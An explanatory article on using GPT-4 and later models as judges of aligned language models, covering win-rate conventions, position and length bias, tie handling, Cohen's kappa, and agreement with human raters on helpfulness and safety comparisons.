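# GPT-4 Win Rates for Aligned Models: Agreement with Human Judges and the Effect of Response Length

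## What is a GPT-4 win rate?

A GPT-4 win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, prefers one model's response to another's. Researchers give GPT-4 a prompt and two responses, ask which is better, and repeat this over a few hundred prompts. One response in each pair comes from the model under evaluation, and the other comes from a fixed baseline, which can be a model or a set of responses. Many papers on aligning language models report the win rate as evidence that a training method works. The win rate is only as reliable as GPT-4's judgments, which may differ from people's and may favour a response because it is long.

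### Aligned models and why GPT-4 came to judge them

A language model that has only learned to predict the next word of a text may continue a question instead of answering it. Alignment is the further work of making the model behave as people intend. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as behaviour consistent with human intention and value, and most uses of the term are about that precise. In practice, developers adjust the model toward helpfulness (how well a response does what the user asked) and safety (how far it avoids causing or assisting harm, which many papers call harmlessness).

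Much of this work uses preference data. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and developers collect many thousands of these comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a separate reward model that predicts which response a rater would choose. They then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Since both methods train on what raters preferred, the natural test is whether people prefer the new model's responses.

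Older benchmarks are poor at detecting this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared a base model, LLaMA-7B, with a version fine-tuned on about 3,000 conversations. Fine-tuning raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 35.2 to 37.3. It raised the average grade on MT-Bench, the paper's own set of open-ended questions, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. GPT-4 gave those grades, so the comparison is a little circular, though the paper also notes that users strongly prefer fine-tuned chat models to their base models. Metrics that count word overlap with a reference text do no better than the older benchmarks, because an open-ended prompt has many good responses that share few words.

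Asking people to compare models' responses is slow and expensive. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, and got about 3,000 votes on the responses of six models to 80 questions. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, collected around 30,000 votes in its first month, but it depends on a steady supply of users. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) reject Chatbot Arena as a tool for model development because it is too expensive. A team that wants to compare many training variants needs an evaluation it can run repeatedly. GPT-4 can judge responses on demand and explain each judgment in writing. Zheng and colleagues found that it agreed with human raters on over 80% of non-tied votes, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

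### From prompts to verdicts

An evaluation begins with a set of prompts. AlpacaEval, one of the most used benchmarks, has 805 instructions meant to represent what users typed into a public demo of an early chat model. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Neither set targets safety, so researchers who want to test it use prompts more likely to draw out harmful responses. Lou and colleagues, for example, used 700 test prompts from a safety dataset.

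A win rate also depends on the baseline, so a figure of 70% means little unless the reader knows which model was used for comparison. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo, a later and stronger model in the GPT-4 family, and even the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has a win rate of only 15.8% against it. Papers that propose a training method often use the model before that training as the baseline, which makes a high win rate much easier to get.

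The researchers then put the prompt and both responses into a judge prompt. In the default version from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 is to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must write a short explanation before it gives a verdict, and the verdict is a single letter: A, B, or C for a tie. The prompt also contains explicit instructions to ignore the order of the responses and their length. (Whether such instructions work is a separate matter.)

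The prompt's wording affects what GPT-4 judges. Lou and colleagues run two comparisons on each pair of responses. For helpfulness, they tell GPT-4 to disregard safety, and for safety, they ask it which response is more harmful or toxic. In both prompts they tell it to declare ties sparingly, so the number of ties depends partly on their phrasing.

The prompt can also change how many errors the judge makes. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing the responses in both orders, for 20 trials in all. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect response as correct in 14 trials. This fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem itself before grading, and to 3 when the researchers obtained its solution separately and supplied it as a reference. GPT-4 could often solve the problems it misjudged, but the responses it was grading misled it.

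AlpacaEval's judge returns a probability instead of a letter. The win rate is the average probability that the evaluated model's response is better, taken over the 805 instructions and multiplied by 100. Other evaluations have GPT-4 grade each response alone on a scale of 1 to 10, and researchers can compare the grades to get pairwise verdicts.

### Position bias and the second run

The order in which a judge reads two responses can decide its verdict, which is called position bias. To measure it with responses of similar quality, Zheng and colleagues sampled GPT-3.5 twice on each of the 80 first-turn questions in MT-Bench. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and instructed it to ignore the order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever response came first on 30%, and favoured whichever came second on 5%. Its verdict therefore depended on the order for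 28 of the 80 questions.

The other judges in the test did worse. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46.2% of pairs and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 23.8%. Claude-v1 was inconsistent partly because of the labels given to the two assistants. When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%. Renaming made almost no difference to GPT-4.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 compared responses from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to a question about business etiquette in Japan. It compared them in both orders, and each time it praised the response in first place as more detailed. Both explanations are fluent, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

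The 65% figure comes from a deliberately hard test, with pairs that people could not always tell apart either, so it doesn't measure GPT-4's error rate on ordinary comparisons. Order has less effect when one response is clearly better, but a paper claiming a modest improvement gets its result from the close cases.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison twice with the order swapped. Zheng and colleagues adopted a conservative version, in which a model wins only if the judge prefers its response in both orders, and a flipped verdict counts as a tie. Running both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge. AlpacaEval uses a cheaper method, which randomises the order and relies on the bias averaging out over many prompts. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three worked examples of good verdicts to the judge prompt. Consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but a consistent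 judge can still be wrong, and they were unsure whether the examples would introduce new biases. Each call also cost four times as much.

### Counting the verdicts

Suppose a team has GPT-4 compare its new model with a baseline on 200 prompts, showing each pair of responses in both orders. GPT-4 prefers the new model in both orders on 90 prompts and the baseline in both orders on 60. On the remaining 50, it declares a tie or its verdict changes with the order. The team could report four different headline numbers from these verdicts.

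| Treatment of the 50 ties and flips | Calculation | Result | Result if wins equalled losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 90 / (90 + 60) | 60% | 50% |
| Counted as half a win | (90 + 25) / 200 | 57.5% | 50% |
| Counted as not a win | 90 / 200 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Net score | (90 − 60) / 200 | +15% | 0% |

The last column matters most. When a quarter of the verdicts are ties, an evenly matched model would win 37.5% of comparisons, so a model with a 45% win rate won more often than it lost.

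How ties are counted can even change which of two models comes out ahead. A second model that wins 100 comparisons against the same baseline, loses 80 and ties 20 would trail the first model if ties are dropped (55.6% against 60%), if they count as half a win (55% against 57.5%) and on the net score (+10% against +15%). It would lead by 50% to 45% if ties stay in the total but don't count as wins. Dropping ties also hides how few comparisons produced a winner. A model with 10 wins, 5 losses and 185 ties would have a win rate of 66.7%.

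The example also shows how much position bias can change a win rate. If all 50 undecided prompts were flips and GPT-4 chose the first response each time, a team that ran only one order would report 140 wins out of 200, or 70%, with its own model always first, and 45% with it always second. Randomising the order for each prompt gives 57.5% on average, the same as counting each flip as half a win, and a single randomised run would typically be within about two percentage points of that.

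Papers use "win rate" for different measures. Zheng and colleagues plot win rates without ties. AlpacaEval's average of probabilities behaves like the half-win rule, in that a baseline compared with itself scores 50%. Lou and colleagues use the phrase for a net score, wins minus losses over all comparisons, so some of their safety figures are negative, down to −32.7%. Their headline result is a gain of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in safety over the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Someone who took 36.0% for an ordinary win rate would wrongly conclude that the method had made the model less safe. Adding 100 to a net score and dividing by two converts it to the half-win convention, which gives 70.6% for helpfulness and 68.0% for safety.

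### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

To find out whether GPT-4's verdicts match those of people, researchers have both compare the same pairs of responses. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters, human or model, give the same verdict. Here is an invented set of 100 comparisons without ties:

| | Human prefers new model | Human prefers baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 prefers new model | 55 | 15 |
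| GPT-4 prefers baseline | 10 | 20 |

The two agree on 55 + 20 comparisons, so the agreement rate is 75%.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. GPT-4 chose the new model 70% of the time and the human chose it 65% of the time. If each had picked at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen the new model in 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of comparisons and the baseline in 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5%, for a total agreement of 56%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance, which gives (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

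The correction matters most when one verdict dominates. A judge that always chose the new model would agree with this human on 65% of comparisons, but the agreement expected by chance is also 65%, so its kappa is 0.

Ties complicate agreement rates as well as win rates. Two raters who choose evenly at random agree a third of the time if ties are allowed and half the time if they are not. Zheng and colleagues report agreement rates both with and without ties, and the two kinds of rate are not comparable.

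Open-ended prompts have no answer key, and people disagree about which response is better, sometimes for good reasons, so no judge can agree with every rater on every comparison. To decide whether GPT-4's rate of agreement with humans is good, researchers compare it with how often two humans agree on the same material.

Agreement between human raters is a benchmark for a judge, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose that on each comparison, each rater sides with the majority view 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of comparisons, while a judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a single rater on 90%. A judge can therefore beat the human figure by being less erratic than one person, without any insight that people lack. If the raters are careless, or all favor some surface feature of the text, a judge can also match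 the human figure without being right.

### Which GPT-4?

"GPT-4" is the name of a family of models. OpenAI publishes dated versions of them, called snapshots. Users can lock in a snapshot to keep the model's behaviour consistent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page. Papers from 2023 and 2024 may have used the original GPT-4 of March or June 2023, GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 onward, or GPT-4o from May 2024 onward, so readers can't tell which model was the judge if a paper gives only the family name.

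The snapshots perform differently when they are the models under evaluation. On AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues list win rates of 22.1% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 15.8% for the June 2023 version, with the same judge and baseline. This gap is a reason not to treat the snapshots as interchangeable, though it doesn't prove that they would differ as judges.

Most of them are no longer available. The dates below come from the mid-2026 schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and the list OpenAI published in November 2026.

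| Snapshot | Family | End of access through OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | GPT-4 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | GPT-4 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | GPT-4 Turbo | 26 March 2026, also listed for 23 October |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | GPT-4 Turbo | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | GPT-4 Turbo | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | GPT-4o | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 |
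| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 |

A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* reported that gpt-4-1106-preview, the one model with a double entry, had stopped working after the March date. An independent tracker, endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, also gives 23 October 2026 as the end of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. As of November 2026, the only judges still available from these three families are two GPT-4o snapshots, which will remain available until mid-January. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this is unlikely to help someone who wants to check a published table.

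This means most researchers can no longer repeat the older evaluations as published. AlpacaEval's standard judge was a GPT-4 Turbo model, so nobody without special access can run the original procedure on a new model and compare the result with the old leaderboard. A different judge may give a different win rate for the same responses, so a gap between an old figure and a new one could reflect the change of judge as well as the change of model. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that the examples they generated with gpt-4-0314 might not reproduce on later versions.

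Saved data remains useful after the judge model is no longer available. If a team has kept GPT-4's individual verdicts, others can recount them under a different rule for ties or compute kappa. If the responses were saved, researchers can use a newer judge to compare old and new models, as long as it judges all of them. They can also test any later judge against the 3,000 human expert votes from MT-Bench, which are public.

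## How often does GPT-4 agree with people on which response is more helpful?

In the best-known study, when GPT-4 and a human rater both pick a winner, they pick the same response about 85% of the time, slightly more often than two humans do. The figure falls to 66% when ties are counted. Two related projects that made raters choose a winner every time found agreement rates between 65% and 69%. Most of the difference between these figures comes from how each study handled comparisons with no clear winner.

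### The MT-Bench votes

In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues collected responses to their 80 two-turn questions from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. LLaMA-13B is a base model with no chat training, so some of the pairs of responses were very unequal. If GPT-4's verdict changed when the two responses were shown in the opposite order, it counted as a tie.

The 58 raters came from more than ten universities, and each judged at least 20 questions. They saw two anonymous responses and voted after the first turn and again after the second. Their instructions were close to GPT-4's judge prompt, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. For some mathematics and reasoning questions, they could also look at a reference solution. Raters and GPT-4 both gave one verdict on overall quality, so "more helpful" here means "better overall". Zheng and colleagues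 acknowledge that they largely neglected safety.

The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen rater and how often two raters agreed with each other, with the number of votes compared in brackets.

| | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties dropped | 85% (859) | 81% (479) |
| First turn, ties counted | 66% (1,343) | 63% (721) |
| Second turn, ties dropped | 85% (864) | 82% (474) |
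| Second turn, ties counted | 66% (1,325) | 67% (707) |

A fair summary of the table is that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, not more often. The claim that it agrees more often comes from the first row, where GPT-4 leads by four points. The standard error of that difference would be about two points if all the votes were independent, but they weren't, because the same raters and questions recur. On the second turn with ties counted, agreement between humans is one point higher than agreement between GPT-4 and humans.

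Most disagreements between GPT-4 and human raters involve ties. When both name a winner, they usually name the same one. On the first turn, both named a winner in 859 of 1,343 comparisons. In the other 484, at least one of them saw a tie, and the rounded percentages imply that both saw one in only about 156, or a third. Two human raters did no better, both seeing a tie in roughly 27% of such cases on the first turn and 36% on the second.

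Dropping ties can also make a poor judge look like a good one. Claude-v1 agreed with humans on 85% of non-tied first-turn votes, the same as GPT-4, even though its verdicts changed with the order of the responses on most of the near-identical pairs described earlier. Since a flipped verdict counts as a tie, dropping ties removes the comparisons on which the judge was least reliable. This left 48% of Claude-v1's comparisons and 64% of GPT-4's. With ties counted, Claude-v1's agreement with humans fell to 54%. Reports of agreement without ties therefore need to include the share of comparisons that remained.

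The researchers voted on some pairs themselves. GPT-4 agreed with 92% of their non-tied votes on the first turn and 88% on the second, which is higher than its agreement with the recruited raters. The researchers may have voted more carefully, in which case some of GPT-4's disagreements with the recruited raters were the raters' mistakes. But the researchers also wrote the judge prompt, so GPT-4 may have agreed with them more because the prompt reflects their priorities. Each turn has only about 200 of these votes.

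When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said it was in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better, but raters may also have deferred to a fluent argument. GPT-4 can write equally fluent explanations for opposite verdicts on the same pair, as it did with the responses about business etiquette, so a rater's change of mind is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right.

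### Easy pairs and close ones

The study's second dataset is a random sample of 3,000 single-turn votes from Chatbot Arena, cast from 2,114 internet addresses and covering nine models. GPT-4 agreed with the users on 87% of non-tied votes and on 64% with ties counted. GPT-3.5 and Claude were again close to GPT-4 with ties dropped (83% and 84%) but did much worse with ties counted (54% and 53%).

Chatbot Arena voters wrote their own prompts and knew what they wanted from a response, while graduate students judging someone else's question could only guess. It is reassuring that GPT-4's agreement figures were almost the same for both groups. We can't compare them with agreement between voters, however, because each Chatbot Arena conversation has only one voter.

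All these rates are averages over many pairs of models. Zheng and colleagues calculated GPT-4's agreement with humans separately for each pair, excluding ties, and compared it with the difference between the two models' win rates. Agreement was about 70% for models of similar strength and rose to nearly 100% for those furthest apart, so averages will be high in studies that include many lopsided pairs.

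Alignment papers often compare a model with the version from before its latest stage of training, and the two may be close in quality. GPT-4 is less reliable on such close comparisons, so 70% is a better guess at its agreement rate with people than 85%. If the two labels are used equally often, 70% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.40, and 85% to a kappa of 0.70.

### Raters who had to choose

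In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated raters for testing training methods cheaply and checked them against people. They screened 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. The workers saw an instruction and two responses and had to pick one response, with no ties allowed.

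The simulated raters were 13 combinations of prompts and OpenAI models, including GPT-4. This pool agreed with the majority vote of three workers 65% of the time, and a fourth worker, whose vote was not counted in the majority, agreed with it 66% of the time. One GPT-4 prompt used alone reached 68%. The simulated raters again matched the majority about as often as another person did, but the 65% and 66% are far below the 81% and 85% from MT-Bench.

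The missing tie button probably explains most of the drop. Two MT-Bench raters agreed on 81% of the first-turn pairs on which both named a winner, and these made up about two-thirds of the total. If they had tossed a coin on the remaining third, they would have agreed on about 71% of all pairs. That covers ten of the fifteen points between 81% and 66%. Less expert raters or more closely matched responses could account for the rest. (The workers' target was also a majority of three, which should be easier to match than one person's vote, so the gap left to explain is a little larger than five points.)

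AlpacaEval compared judges on the same kind of data, with four workers labeling each of about 650 pairs. The human score is how often one worker's vote matches the majority of the other three, averaged over all four workers. AlpacaEval scored each judge the same way, so the rates below are comparable. The last two columns split the disagreement into systematic and random error. Systematic error, which the project calls bias, is the share of pairs on which a judge's most common verdict differs from the most common human one. Random error, which it calls variance, is how often a single verdict differs from the usual verdict of the same rater or group.

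| Judge | Agreement with human majority | Systematic error | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 69.2% | 28.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm prompt | 66.4% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4, prompt from the Chatbot Arena group | 65.3% | 31.6% | 15.9% |
| One human worker | 65.7% | 0% by definition | 34.3% |
| Claude | 65.3% | 32.4% | 18.5% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 39.4% | 34.1% |
| Always choose the longer response | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0% |

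GPT-4's agreement varied by four points depending on the prompt and settings, from just below the human figure to clearly above it. More troublingly, a rule that only counts characters (last row) comes within 3.5 points of a human worker. A judge could therefore reach 65% or 69% agreement on this data without evaluating the content very well. With two balanced labels, the kappas are about 0.38 for the best GPT-4 judge, 0.31 for a human and 0.24 for the length rule.

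### What it means to match a human rater

In the AlpacaEval table, a single human worker and GPT-4 have similar agreement rates but make quite different errors. A single worker disagrees with the majority about a third of the time, but different workers disagree on different pairs, so their errors tend to cancel out when enough workers judge each pair. GPT-4 mostly repeats the same errors. One GPT-4 verdict disagrees with the human majority on about 31% of pairs, and taking its most common verdict over four runs only reduces this to about 28%. Adding human raters therefore improves an evaluation more than rerunning GPT-4 does.

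As AlpacaEval's developers point out, the 28% is probably too high because four votes are a rough guide to what most people would prefer. But the general pattern is clear enough, and Dubois and colleagues also found it in the AlpacaFarm data. There, a held-out vote from a single GPT-4 judge differed from that judge's majority 10% of the time, compared with 35% for humans.

Human disagreement also limits the score that any judge can reach. Two raters in the MT-Bench study gave opposite verdicts on 19% of the non-tied first-turn pairs, so no judge could have matched them both. Zheng and colleagues calculated that even the majority verdict agrees with individual votes only 90% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans is between the 81% agreement among humans and this 90% ceiling.

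They conclude that GPT-4's judgments are close to the majority view, which would explain why it agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. Their direct test doesn't show this. If GPT-4 followed the majority and individual raters strayed from it at random, GPT-4 should match the majority more often than it matches individuals, but it agreed with both 85% of the time. The test is weak because each majority verdict had only about 1.6 votes, so the "majority" was often one person. The data are compatible with GPT-4 matching the consensus well or only moderately well.

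The agreement studies support using GPT-4 in place of one additional rater like those the researchers recruited, on similar prompts and models, but they don't show that its judgments are correct. AlpacaEval's developers noticed that both their human raters and automatic judges tended to favour style, such as length and the presence of lists, over factual accuracy.

The results may also not carry over to other material. Bavaresco (2025) tested 11 models against human annotations in 20 datasets and found that a model could be reliable on some tasks and poor on others. Reliability also varied with the property being evaluated, the expertise of the human raters, and whether a person or a model had written the text. Bavaresco recommended validating a judge against human judgments before using it. Most researchers who report a GPT-4 win rate could do this with a few hundred votes on their own prompts.

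### Newer judges on the same votes

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models from nine providers as judges in March and April 2026. The oldest model dated from spring 2024, and the original GPT-4 was not included. The paper used 2,391 comparisons from the public MT-Bench votes and 350 from JudgeBench. JudgeBench covers areas such as mathematics and coding, and labels responses by objective correctness instead of preference.

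"Exact match" in this study is the share of comparisons where the judge's verdict matched the human's, excluding those the human called a tie. Here are seven of the 21 judges.

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench exact match | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 |
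| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 83.0% | 0.451 | 75.1% | 0.487 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78.8% | 0.376 | 69.6% | 0.372 |

Two years of progress made almost no visible difference on MT-Bench, where all 21 judges have an exact match between 78.8% and 85.1% and a kappa between 0.376 and 0.511. Kappa has a wider range on JudgeBench, from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

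The newer judges may be better than the GPT-4 of 2023 at predicting human votes, even though their rates in the MT-Bench column are similar. The two studies dropped different comparisons. Zheng and colleagues removed the pairs on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the responses, and these tend to be hard. Norman and colleagues took one verdict for each pair and removed only the human ties, so the newer judges reached similar rates on a harder set. Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of the models that had it, which may have lowered some of those models' rates.

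More likely, the range is narrow because judges already score close to the maximum possible on MT-Bench. Its responses come from models of early 2023, many of the pairs are easy, and the human votes on the rest are noisy. Even a judge that always identified the better response would lose points whenever a rater chose the worse one. Norman and colleagues likewise argue that preference labels hide real differences between strong judges.

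The JudgeBench figures matter for older win rates because GPT-4o is closely related to the models that judged many of them. It agreed with people on MT-Bench about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it identified the correct response in only two-thirds of JudgeBench pairs, compared with half for guessing. High agreement with human preferences did not mean that it could reliably tell correct responses from incorrect ones on difficult material. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 often accepted incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

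### Does raw agreement overstate by 33 to 41 points?

Norman and colleagues subtract kappa from exact match and call the difference "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench, it is between 33.8 and 41.3 points for every judge. They conclude that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by that amount, and that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

Correcting for chance can't by itself turn 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.48. With two balanced labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The paper gives a chance rate of about one-third for MT-Bench, as with three balanced labels, which would raise kappa to (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%. Two raters would only reach that if they both favored the same label and each chose it more than 80% of the time, but Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench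 labels as balanced.

The two figures probably cover different comparisons. Exact match leaves out the human ties, while kappa appears to include them as a third label, although the paper doesn't state this explicitly. With three balanced labels, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of 65% (0.33 + 0.48 × 0.67). That is nearly the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties counted, which converts to a kappa of 0.49.

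On this reading, the 37-point fall from 85% to 0.48 has two parts. Including ties lowers raw agreement by 20 points, from 85% to 65%, and correcting for chance removes the other 17. If the correction for chance comes first, it removes 15 points and including ties removes 22. In either order, ties account for slightly more than half of the gap. The exact split depends on how often each judge declares a tie, but the two parts would still be similar in size for a judge that rarely does.

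The results on RewardBench, the third benchmark in the study, support this reading. RewardBench has two labels and no ties, and the researchers randomised the order to balance the labels, so correcting for chance should lower the agreement figure by about the judge's error rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has an exact match of 94.3% and a kappa of 0.879, a difference of 6.4 points, which is close to its error rate of 5.7%. Balanced labels make chance agreement as low as it can be when raters use the labels in similar proportions, but Norman and colleagues say that balanced labels raise chance agreement on MT-Bench and that this explains the larger gap there.

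Their advice to report kappa is still good, and 85% does give too favourable an impression if readers forget that it excludes ties. But a kappa near 0.48 is similar to the figure for two humans on MT-Bench, which the same calculation puts at about 0.45 on the first turn and 0.51 on the second. About half of the 21 judges are in that range, and most of the others are just below it.

### Does GPT-4 favour its own responses?

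A judge that prefers text like its own could agree with people most of the time and still favour one model. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave its own responses a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, with ties dropped. Claude-v1 gave its own responses a win rate 25% higher than human raters did. Both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues said they could not determine whether this was self-preference, because the data were limited and the differences small. A controlled test would need the same response in two models' styles, and changing the style without changing the quality is hard.

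GPT-4 could give its own responses a higher win rate than people do without favouring them. It was the strongest model in the study, and a judge that makes fewer random errors than people will give the strongest model a higher win rate. Suppose most people would prefer GPT-4's response on 80% of prompts, and each rater departs from the majority view 10% of the time. The raters will report a win rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, while a judge that always follows the majority will report 80%.

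The *AlpacaFarm* results fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-4's win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, was 79.0% with the simulated raters and 69.8% with the human workers. ChatGPT's win rate was also higher with the simulated raters (61.4%, compared with 52.9%), but the win rate of text-davinci-001, a weaker OpenAI model, was lower (24.4%, compared with 32.5%). All three simulated win rates are further from 50% than the human ones, as they would be if the simulated raters made fewer random errors. The base model LLaMA-7B is an exception, with a win rate of 11.3% from the simulated raters and 6.5% from the human workers. Dubois and colleagues had asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT for short responses, so length is unlikely to explain much of the two models' advantage.

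There is also some evidence that judges tend to prefer responses from models similar to themselves, probably because of shared training data. AlpacaEval's developers took it as a sign of this that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did quite differently on a leaderboard judged by Claude than on one judged by GPT-4. They also warn that GPT-4 may favour models fine-tuned on its own text. This concern applies to many open models of the period, including Vicuna, which learned from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. A team that trains on GPT-4's responses and reports a GPT-4 win rate can check for the problem by having a judge from another developer compare the same pairs.

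## How often does GPT-4 agree with people on which response is safer?

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with trained safety raters on 67% of response pairs, and on fewer than 60% when the prompts concerned self-harm or misinformation. The overall rate is about the same as GPT-4's agreement with people on helpfulness when ties count. But GPT-4 can favour a response simply because it sounds safe. When the researchers added only an apology to the start of a response, GPT-4 Turbo almost always judged the apologetic version safer.

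### Ranking two responses and labelling one

A safety win rate only ranks responses, so a model whose responses are all harmful can still win every comparison if the baseline's are worse. In other evaluations, the judge labels each response on its own as safe or unsafe. This gives the share of unsafe responses, but it doesn't distinguish mildly bad responses from dangerous ones.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of judgment from people for *Safe RLHF*. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, in three rounds to make it more helpful and safer, and named the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for safety and once for helpfulness. The table shows how the safe and unsafe labels were distributed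 within those pairs.

| Round | Pairs | Both safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,335 | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| 2 | 30,523 | 62% | 18% | 21% |
| 3 | 33,300 | 83% | 11% | 6% |

Most rankings therefore compared two responses with the same label. In the first round, the crowdworkers often had to decide which of two harmful responses was worse, and in the third they mostly had to decide which of two responses they had already labeled safe was safer. Disagreement about such pairs is not surprising.

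Safety rankings are also harder for a model to predict than safe-or-unsafe labels. Dai and colleagues trained a model on the crowdworkers' judgments from all three rounds. In testing, it matched their labels 86% of the time but their rankings only 70% of the time. The model was not GPT-4, but the labels and rankings came from the same people judging the same kind of material, so the difference between the two tasks probably explains much of the gap. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant likewise note that their agreement rates for pairs are well below those other researchers have reported for judges scoring single responses. They suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation.

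A high agreement rate on labels can still mean very little. On the evaluation prompts, the crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. A judge that called everything safe would agree with them on 47% of Alpaca-7B's responses and on more than 97% of Beaver-v3's, though its kappa would be 0 both times. (One-sided errors like these can distort win rates too.)

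### Eleven judges and 2,303 pairs

For the study of pairs, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, of the AI company Cohere, had specialist safety annotators write 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material (CSAM), sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, generated the responses, which the researchers grouped into 2,303 pairs.

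Trained raters then chose the safer response in each pair. For four of the areas, three raters judged each pair and the majority decided. For CSAM, which makes up half of the dataset, two outside specialists judged each pair, and the more senior one's verdict stood if they disagreed.

The eleven judges came from five model families. Each received a short description of the task and two worked examples, and had to choose one of the two responses or a tie, without explanation. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the agreement. Here are seven of the judges, with the number of pairs in brackets.

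| Judge | All pairs (2,303) | CSAM (1,152) | Sexually explicit (484) | Toxicity (428) | Misinformation (131) | Self-harm (108) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 78% | 59% | 69% | 60% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 76% | 61% | 70% | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 75% | 63% | 68% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 73% | 60% | 67% | 59% | 56% |
| Mistral Large | 68% | 69% | 73% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
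| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 71% | 61% | 65% | 59% | 58% |
| Command R Plus | 62% | 66% | 55% | 64% | 50% | 47% |

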